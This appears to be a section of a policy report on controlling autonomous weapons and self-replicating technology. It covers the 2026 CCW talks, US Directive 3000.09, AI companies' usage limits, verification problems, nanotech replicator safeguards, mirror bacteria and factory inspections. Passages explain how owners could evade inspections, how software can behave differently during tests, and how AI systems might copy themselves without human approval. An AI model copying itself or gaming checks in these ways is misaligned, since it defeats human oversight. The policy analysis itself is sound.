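The experts met formally for 30 days over three years. Their report gave states an agreed text to work from, but after painful cuts. Austria complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute. UNODA's list of documents (2026) includes a revised draft dated 3 September, the day before the group adopted its report. In The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), Nicole van Rooijen of the campaign Stop Killer Robots accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the text.

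Political pressure for a treaty was also growing. In August, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric renewed a joint appeal for binding rules. ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* reported that they warned a race towards greater autonomy was "already well underway".

On 29 October the General Assembly's First Committee, in which all UN members discuss disarmament, voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, for a resolution calling for negotiations, according to Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China, Iran and Saudi Arabia were among those that abstained. A year earlier, the General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) had only asked for work on the experts' text "with a view to future negotiations".

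Countries could vote for the resolution without promising to accept a treaty. Reuters counted around 100 countries that wanted binding rules soon, and NPR counted at least 50 that wanted a strict timetable. China has committed to very little, saying it favours a binding instrument "when conditions have matured".

Governments and campaign groups had made several proposals by the time the Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) opened on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing without human control. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), three campaign groups asked for a protocol to be negotiated within a year. The United States preferred five years of work on nonbinding guidelines.

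### What the conference agreed

Any one of the CCW's 128 parties can block a decision. On the first day of the conference, Russia held up the agenda by demanding that observers speak only at the end of the session, which no other state supported. Russia later objected to the rules of procedure, forcing the conference to cancel some formal meetings, according to the Reuters report in Chronicle.lu's *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026).

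Delegates argued over a few words through the last night and finished after four in the morning on 21 November. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thoeni, explained in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* that it settled on "develop" because some delegates had refused to accept "negotiate". The Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), gives the verb as "elaborate".

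The group of experts now has two years to develop an instrument. It can also recommend the instrument's legal form, which could be a binding protocol, according to Anews. The mandate does not guarantee a treaty or a ban on any particular weapon.

The United States, Russia and Israel all opposed a binding mandate, and Russia did the most to disrupt the meeting. Chronicle.lu names all three as opponents of quick, binding rules but attributes the weakened outcome to Russia's opposition. The Los Angeles Times reports that activists accused both Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language, though advocacy groups mostly blamed Russia for that week's obstruction. It is unclear whether the United States or Israel would have blocked a binding mandate alone, because Russia's resistance meant that neither had to.

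Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but admitted that Guterres had wanted a treaty completed by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted the missed opportunity. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute complained that states had agreed only to a fourteenth year of talks.

Supporters of a treaty could negotiate outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) and let a majority decide, as governments did with the landmine treaty of 1997 and the cluster munitions treaty of 2008. In Chronicle.lu, some observers and former military officials recommend preparing for such a process. South Africa wants a binding mandate, but in September it warned against moving the talks because the major military powers take part in the CCW.

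A treaty without the United States, Russia and China would not limit the largest arsenals. It could still discourage companies and banks from supporting these weapons, as the landmine treaty did. The ICRC cites that treaty as proof that states can ban unacceptable weapons. But countries may leave such a treaty when they feel threatened, as Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states left the landmine treaty because they fear a Russian attack.

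The CCW's 1995 ban on blinding lasers has lasted better. States adopted it before their armies relied on those lasers, so they had little to give up. Armies already rely on autonomous weapons, so states would have to give up more to limit them.

### What Washington requires of itself

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires weapons to allow people to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve every target, so a commander who decides where to send a weapon, for how long and against what type of target might meet the standard.

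Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before the armed forces receive them. The directive exempts some systems, such as supervised defences that protect bases or ships from sudden attacks. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the reviews for an urgent military need.

The reviews could catch an unreliable weapon, especially since the directive requires realistic testing. But the directive doesn't limit how many weapons the military can buy, and outsiders can't inspect the results. A future administration could also rewrite the directive without a vote in Congress.

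### Can AI companies refuse?

Some companies have tried to set their own limits. In early 2026 the US Defense Department wanted permission to use Claude, an AI model made by the American company Anthropic, for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, arguing that current AI was not reliable enough for such weapons. The department denied wanting to use Claude for either purpose, but said a supplier should not restrict the military's lawful use of a product.

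In late February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the department labelled the company a risk to its supply chain. Anthropic sued. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures in March, but in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related order while it considered the case.

OpenAI, a rival company, reached its own agreement with the department on the day of Trump's order. Its published terms forbid using its AI to independently direct autonomous weapons wherever law or department policy requires human control. This restriction is weaker than a complete ban because Directive 3000.09 doesn't require a person to approve each target. OpenAI also said it would provide its models only through the cloud, so the military couldn't install them on a drone.

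These terms matter for planning attacks or coordinating a large force, where a general AI model might be useful, but they would hardly affect a simple hunter-killer, which needs only recognition software. Developers can download the building blocks of such software for free and train it themselves.

A company may notice forbidden uses of its AI model if customers run it through the company's cloud service. Detecting them is much harder on a secret military network, and almost impossible if anyone can download the model. Limits on hardware are also hard to enforce. The Chinese manufacturer DJI suspended sales to Russia and Ukraine in April 2022, but both armies kept flying its drones.

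### Could anyone detect a breach?

Most of the proposed limits depend on software, which is easy to hide or change. The table shows what inspectors would have to establish for each kind of limit and how an owner could evade it.

| Limit | What inspectors would have to establish | How an owner could evade it |
|---|---|---|
| No weapons that target people | What the software can recognise and attack | Install different software after the inspection |
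| Limits on area and duration | Whether the weapon obeys its boundary and timer | Change the settings before launch |
| A person approves each attack | Who gave the order, and when | Forge the records or leave some out |
| Limits on size or explosive charge | The dimensions and weight | Hide small drones or arm civilian ones |
| Export controls | Who finally receives the drones and parts | Buy through middlemen |
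| Self-deactivation | How often the mechanism fails in tests | Remove the mechanism or reset its clock |

Inspectors could test a drone without seeing its source code by placing dummies and old vehicles on a firing range and recording which ones it attacks. But software can behave differently during a test. Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars that detected emissions tests and ran more cleanly during them. A similar hidden mode in a drone would be difficult to find if states follow Turkey in refusing to share their code.

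Wreckage can provide evidence after an attack. Investigators could read the recognition software found at Zaporizhzhia, for example, but only because it was not encrypted. A missing antenna is weaker evidence.

In 2013 Mark Gubrud and Altmann suggested that states keep a sealed record of every attack, including the sensor data and the operator's commands. The state would calculate a hash, a short code that would no longer match the record if anyone altered it, and deposit it with an outside body. If somebody later questioned an attack, the state would release the record, and inspectors could check it against the code.

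This scheme would let an honest state prove its innocence without revealing its secrets in advance. But a dishonest state could fail to register an attack. It could also enter a false command, because the code proves only that nobody changed the record after it was entered. The scheme would work best where outsiders already knew of an attack and could demand the file.

Inspectors can count weapons more easily than they can examine the software, at least when the numbers are large, because big factories are hard to hide. But counts would reveal a breach only if a treaty limited the total number of weapons, including piloted drones that an army could quickly make autonomous. If a treaty banned only autonomous weapons, a state could declare 10 million piloted drones, show them all to inspectors, and install autonomous software after the inspectors left.

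States have limited whole classes of weapon before. The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe allowed NATO and the Soviet bloc 20,000 battle tanks each, and inspectors visited bases to count them. Tanks suited such a treaty because they are large, expensive and have no civilian use, none of which is true of small drones. The limits also lasted only as long as governments wanted them, and Russia left the treaty in 2023.

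## What controls on self-replication are proposed, and would they work?

Engineers have proposed several safeguards that could keep a self-copying machine from accidentally multiplying out of control, but a skilled builder who wanted it to multiply could leave them out. Governments have a better chance of controlling large machines than microscopic ones, because large machines need factories and parts that inspectors can find.

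### The Foresight Guidelines

The best-known rules come from the Foresight Institute, an American non-profit that promotes nanotechnology. In February 1999 it held a workshop in Monterey, California, with the related Institute for Molecular Manufacturing. The participants, including Drexler and Merkle, drafted guidelines that the Foresight Institute revised several times up to 2006. The central rule in the 2000 version is that artificial replicators "must not be capable of replication in a natural, uncontrolled environment". The guidelines also discourage designs that could evolve. Only people who had agreed to the guidelines would get the manufacturing technology, but anyone could buy the safe products made with it.

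Every robot that has copied itself in a laboratory already meets the central rule, because it needs modules that people made. An automated industry that bought its chips and motors would also comply, even if it built a billion hunter-killers. The rule does not restrict what a factory makes, yet Jacobstein (2006) accepts in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* that the main danger of molecular factories lies in their products, including cheap weapons in large quantities.

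The guidelines are voluntary. In the 2006 version, companies and governments score their own compliance from 0 to 5. The first company to support the guidelines was Zyvex, which employed Freitas and Merkle, who had both helped write them. Jacobstein hoped that later versions could become the basis for law, enforced through laboratory certificates, surprise inspections and compulsory insurance.

The model for these controls was the regulation of genetic engineering. In 1974 biologists paused some experiments that combined genes from different organisms, and the following year they met at Asilomar, California, to agree on precautions. The US National Institutes of Health turned these into rules for the research it funded, and many private companies followed them voluntarily. *Nanotechnology and Regulatory Policy* (2003), by the law professor Glenn Reynolds, calls this the most successful control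 of a technology in the twentieth century. He thinks it worked largely because scientists expected one another to behave well.

But he also reports that the epidemics people had feared turned out not to be a real threat. The rules therefore never had to contain anything as dangerous as a free-living replicator, so their success is only weak evidence that similar rules could contain one.

### Safeguards inside the machine

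A safeguard may have to deal with an accident, a thief who tries to misuse a safe machine, or a designer who wants to do harm. The safeguards in the guidelines differ a good deal in how well they handle accidents and theft.

The broadcast architecture, in which machines receive their instructions from outside, would protect well against accidents. A machine that escaped would stop copying itself once it was out of the transmitter's range, and switching off the transmitter would stop all of them. Someone who stole a machine would have to record the signal or build another transmitter to use it, and encryption would make both harder. But an intruder who took over the transmitter could command every machine. An army would also have a reason to leave this safeguard out of a weapon, since an enemy could jam the signal. Drone makers have already removed radio links for that reason.

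Designers could also make a replicator depend on an artificial fuel or a vitamin part that doesn't exist in nature. In 2015 George Church's laboratory at Harvard and Farren Isaacs's at Yale reported testing this idea on *E. coli* bacteria, which they had altered to need an artificial amino acid. In tests on more than a hundred billion cells, neither team found any that survived without it. That is good evidence that dependence on a vitamin can prevent accidents. This dependence would also limit a thief to the number of copies the stolen supply allowed, unless the thief could make more of the vitamin or adapt the machine to use a common substitute.

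Encryption is meant to keep replicators from evolving. Living things evolve because copying errors often make only small changes, a few of which are useful. Under the guidelines, designers would encrypt a replicator's blueprint so that a single error scrambles all of it. A faulty copy would then fail to reproduce. Encryption does not protect the replicator's tools, where errors could still build up.

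Encryption is weaker against thieves, because a machine that builds from an encrypted blueprint must also hold the key. Programmers broke DVD encryption in 1999 after someone found a key in a playback program.

Termination dates are hard to design. If every machine stops after 30 days but each copy starts a new 30-day timer, the population can grow for ever. A fixed calendar date would stop them all, provided their clocks kept working. Reynolds suggests limiting the number of generations instead. If a machine starts with a count of 20, the count falls by one in both parent and copy at each replication, and copying stops at zero, one machine can become at most 2²⁰ machines, or about a million.

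Even a very reliable counter might not be reliable enough. If one copy in a million has a broken counter, there is about a 65 per cent chance that at least one of those million machines can go on multiplying. If designers fitted three counters, and each failed independently once in a million copies, all three would fail together only once in 10¹⁸ copies. Jacobstein argues that layers like these can make a design as safe as anyone wants, but that is true only if the layers fail independently. One bad batch of chips could break all three counters at once.

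An audit trail records which machine made each copy and who ordered it. It could help investigators trace a stolen machine and might deter employees from stealing one, but it can't stop a machine from copying itself. A thief could erase the record unless someone outside the company also held it. The guidelines also suggest routing control signals through the whole machine, so that nobody could remove a working arm and use it separately.

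These controls would not stop a designer who wanted to do harm and could build a replicator without copying a safe one. Jacobstein concedes that a "sophisticated and determined adversary" could get round most built-in controls. Reynolds likewise expects them to prevent accidents but only hinder abuse. This is a serious gap, because accidental grey goo, which the controls would prevent, is already very unlikely.

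### Watching for early signs

In his 2000 paper on ecophagy, Freitas recommended that governments immediately adopt an international moratorium on building machines that forage for their own materials and copy themselves. He would still allow computer simulations of such machines and leave biological experiments under their existing rules. He also recommended using infrared satellites to monitor the whole Earth for unexplained hot spots, and starting a long research programme on defences.

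Satellites would be better at detecting a fast outbreak than a slow one. Current geostationary weather satellites measure heat in squares about two kilometres across, and the ground in each square gives off around 1.6 gigawatts. At Freitas's figure of 100 megajoules per kilogram, replicators building 14 tonnes of new machines a day would add only 1 per cent to that. If they were spread evenly, the square would warm by less than 1°C, which an analyst could easily mistake for dry soil. Solar-powered machines would be even harder to detect, because they would add little heat.

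Freitas therefore also recommended direct sampling of land, sea and air. He expected a malicious attacker to let the machines multiply quietly before using them to cause destruction. Defenders would have the advantage during this quiet phase, because the attacking machines would have to copy themselves and hide, while the defending machines could be devoted entirely to finding them. Once the destruction began, defenders would have to rely mainly on defenses they had already prepared.

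One of his examples illustrates how much preparation that might take. A million sites around the world would each launch 88 kilograms of tiny machines carrying a very fine net to clear the air of floating replicators. Together the nets would cover the Earth and sweep the atmosphere once in about 24 hours. By then the replicators might already have blocked out the sun, but they would multiply much more slowly after that, so the nets could still catch up. The 88,000 tonnes of machines would have to be made in advance, and nobody yet knows how to build them.

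### Would it be safer to give up the technology?

In a 2000 essay, Bill Joy called for "relinquishment", which he described as "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". The policy scholar James Hughes agrees with Joy in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats* (2007) that the danger is real, but considers a worldwide ban on whole technologies politically impossible.

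Freitas and Merkle reply that a ban would make the world more dangerous. They argue that it would not stop everyone, and that those it did stop would mostly be responsible researchers, including those working on defences. A secret programme could then build replicators that nobody else knew how to fight. The first part of their argument has a precedent, because the Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after signing the 1972 treaty that banned such weapons.

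Reynolds argues that a ban stopping 99.999 per cent of research would do as much harm as one that stopped none. He points out that early nanotechnology research needs only computers and microscopes, which some laboratories build themselves, so inspectors would have little to look for.

An imperfect ban could still reduce the danger. Suppose 100 groups each have a 1 per cent chance of building a dangerous replicator. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 63 per cent. If a ban leaves only five groups at work, the chance falls to about 5 per cent. Freitas and Merkle could answer that a replicator built despite the ban would do more harm if there were no defences against it. Whether the extra harm outweighs the lower risk depends on how good the defences would be, and nobody has built any.

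Their historical example is also weak. They quote Reynolds's claim that German missiles fell on London in the Second World War, rather than British missiles on Germany, because of an 1875 British law against private experiments with explosives and rockets. Germany's V-2 came from an enormous army programme, which British hobbyists could hardly have matched.

Joy doubted the defences, and later in 2000 he called a worldwide shield against replicators "so outlandishly dangerous that I can't imagine we would attempt to deploy it". His worry was reasonable, because a shield made of vast numbers of machines that can attack other machines would be worth hijacking. Jacobstein compares such a shield to an immune system and admits that an enemy might turn it against what it protects. By late 2003 Joy had moved closer to his critics, saying that people should do whatever they could to "give the good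 guys a head start".

The two sides always agreed more than the word "relinquishment" suggests. Freitas and Merkle think governments should prohibit any replicator that can evolve or that competes with living things for resources, and enforce the ban nationally and internationally. Phoenix and Drexler also want to prohibit dangerous self-replicating nanomachines. Such a narrow ban would be as hard to enforce as Joy's, but society would give up much less, because factories can make useful products without free-living replicators.

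### What became of the study Congress proposed

In May 2003 the US House of Representatives passed a nanotechnology bill that would have had the National Academy of Sciences study whether the country needed standards for self-replicating nanoscale machines. It would also have covered encryption, defensive technologies and the release of such machines into nature. The Foresight Institute's president had testified to the House Science Committee that April and later advised on the bill's wording.

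Freitas and Merkle complained that the law, as signed, required only a study of whether "molecular self-assembly" was feasible. Reynolds compared this to studying whether computer chips were feasible, since chemists had already made molecules assemble themselves. However, another clause kept self-replicating machines on a list of topics for a study of responsible development.

The National Research Council, which carries out studies for the Academy, addressed both requests in a 2006 review. It concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict how fast, accurate or efficient molecular manufacturing would become, and it favoured funding experiments to test the theory. Its discussion of responsible development mainly covered the health and environmental effects of ordinary nanomaterials.

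### Mirror bacteria as a test of relinquishment

Biologists have since come closer to what Joy wanted. Many of life's molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms. Living things build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. Mirror bacteria would reverse both. *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* (Parker, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) explains the fear that such bacteria could evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants. The viruses and microbes that limit ordinary bacteria might not recognise them either.

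Nobody has made a mirror bacterium. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded nearly $4 million to two universities for work towards mirror cells, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria without strong evidence that they would be safe. Several of them had once hoped to make mirror organisms themselves. The group also published a 299-page technical report. The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* describes their proposal as a moratorium and a public dialogue.

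The warning seems to have worked so far. According to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, the scientists who issued it believe that no researchers are now trying to make mirror bacteria. They estimated in 2024 that the technology was at least a decade away. But BBC Science Focus reports that the UN's scientific advisory board concluded in March 2026 that the ability to develop mirror life was growing, because laboratories had already built several of the basic parts.

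Several organisations have considered how to prevent the creation of mirror life. RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* recommends that the United States work with other scientific powers, especially China. It argues that an agreement limited to American allies could start the competition it was meant to prevent, and that secrecy would fail because the materials and skills are available worldwide. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* calls for global rules and for companies to screen orders of synthetic DNA and RNA. The US National Academies held a workshop that covered possible ways to govern the research, summarised in *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), but a workshop collects opinions and doesn't produce an official recommendation.

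It is uncertain how dangerous a mirror bacterium would be. Scientific advisers to the British government have noted that its reversed molecules might also make it worse at infecting ordinary cells. It would also find less food, because most nutrients in nature would have the wrong handedness.

Mirror bacteria are a good candidate for relinquishment. Researchers would give up little, because they can make mirror molecules for medicines without making a living mirror cell. Few laboratories have the skills to make one, and no company depends on the finished organism. The same is true of foraging replicators, which is a good reason to ban them now. Automated factories would be harder to relinquish, because they would make their owners rich and rival governments would want them for their armies.

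### Inspecting factories and tracking parts

Large machines, such as those in a robot factory, multiply slowly enough for monthly inspections to be useful. An industry that doubles in a year grows by only about 6 per cent between inspections, and one that doubles in six months grows by about 12 per cent. Monthly inspections would be useless against grey goo, because a microscopic replicator that copied itself every 100 seconds could double 36 times in an hour, turning one machine into 69 billion.

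Reynolds explains that nuclear programmes are fairly easy to control because they need large, conspicuous plants, rare materials and specialised equipment. He thinks nanotechnology needs none of these, but an industry able to build millions of robots would need at least large, conspicuous plants and specialised equipment. Controls would be most useful on items that are hard to make and that only a few companies supply.

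Ordinary chips would be a poor choice of part to control, because the industry sells around a trillion chips and other semiconductor devices a year, and a simple drone can use the same ones as a toy. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a way to confirm their location. That might help track the computers that run an automated industry, but not the small chips inside each robot. The machines that make chips are far easier to count, since ASML sells only a few dozen of its most advanced ones each year.

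Motors and batteries present the same problem as chips. Ten million quadcopters need 40 million motors, but the world makes billions of small motors a year, so an order that size could go unnoticed among purchases for fans, toys and cars. Investigators would do better to watch the materials inside the motors.

A country that controls a vital material or part can stop its rivals' machines from multiplying, but that control doesn't restrain the country itself. In April 2025 China began to require export licences for several rare-earth metals and for magnets made from them. Within two months, carmakers in several countries had stopped some production lines because they couldn't get magnets. A self-copying industry that imported its magnets would be just as vulnerable. But the restriction didn't limit China's own factories, and it gave other countries a strong reason to start making magnets themselves.

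Governments could also track production equipment. Hughes describes a proposal by Church that machines that make DNA should carry electronic locators and be designed not to make dangerous sequences. Manufacturers would sell them only to approved laboratories and register them with an international authority. Some Japanese manufacturers already fit their machine tools with a similar control, a sensor that locks the machine if anyone moves it. A skilled owner might disable the sensor, but the manufacturer then wouldn't repair the machine.

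Licensing is the obvious next step, but regulators would have to define what needs a licence. The Japanese company Fanuc has used its own robots to help build more robots for decades, and its factories are not generally considered a threat. A rule covering every factory where robots build robots would include too many harmless ones. A narrower rule could cover sites that make most of their own production equipment and can run for long periods without people. An owner could evade that rule by splitting the work among several sites, so the licensing authority would have to consider everything the company owned.

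Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors make more than 200 visits to civilian chemical plants in a normal year, following procedures that protect trade secrets. The treaty also lets any member demand an inspection of a suspicious site at short notice, but no member did so in its first 25 years. Governments may have feared being wrong in public, or inviting the same demand in return. A treaty on automated factories would probably need frequent routine visits that don't depend on one government accusing another.

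Hughes believes only international agencies with the power to inspect and punish could control self-replicating technologies. He admits that powerful states have resisted giving agencies such powers. The United States and Russia never agreed to inspections of nuclear facilities without limits on time and place, and in 2001 the United States rejected a plan to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. Factories that build robots for ordinary work would hold more commercial secrets than a missile base, and governments would have to open far more of them to inspectors.

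All these controls would work better against a company or a terrorist group, which would find it hard to hide its factories, than against a major power, which could refuse to let inspectors in.

### Red lines for software

Many recent proposals to ban self-replication concern AI software, not machines. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Beijing agreed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. In September 2025, scientists, politicians and others called on governments to agree on red lines for AI by the end of 2026, and gave self-replication as a possible example.

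These red lines would not limit how fast robots multiply, because a program that never copies itself to a new computer without permission could still run an automated factory that builds another factory. A limit on factories would not stop an AI system from copying itself onto existing computers.

If an AI system ran the factories, it might install a copy of itself as the control software in each new one. A rule requiring human approval before an AI copies itself would then apply to new factories too. But the owner could approve a thousand factories in advance, so limiting physical growth would need a separate rule about who may approve each one.
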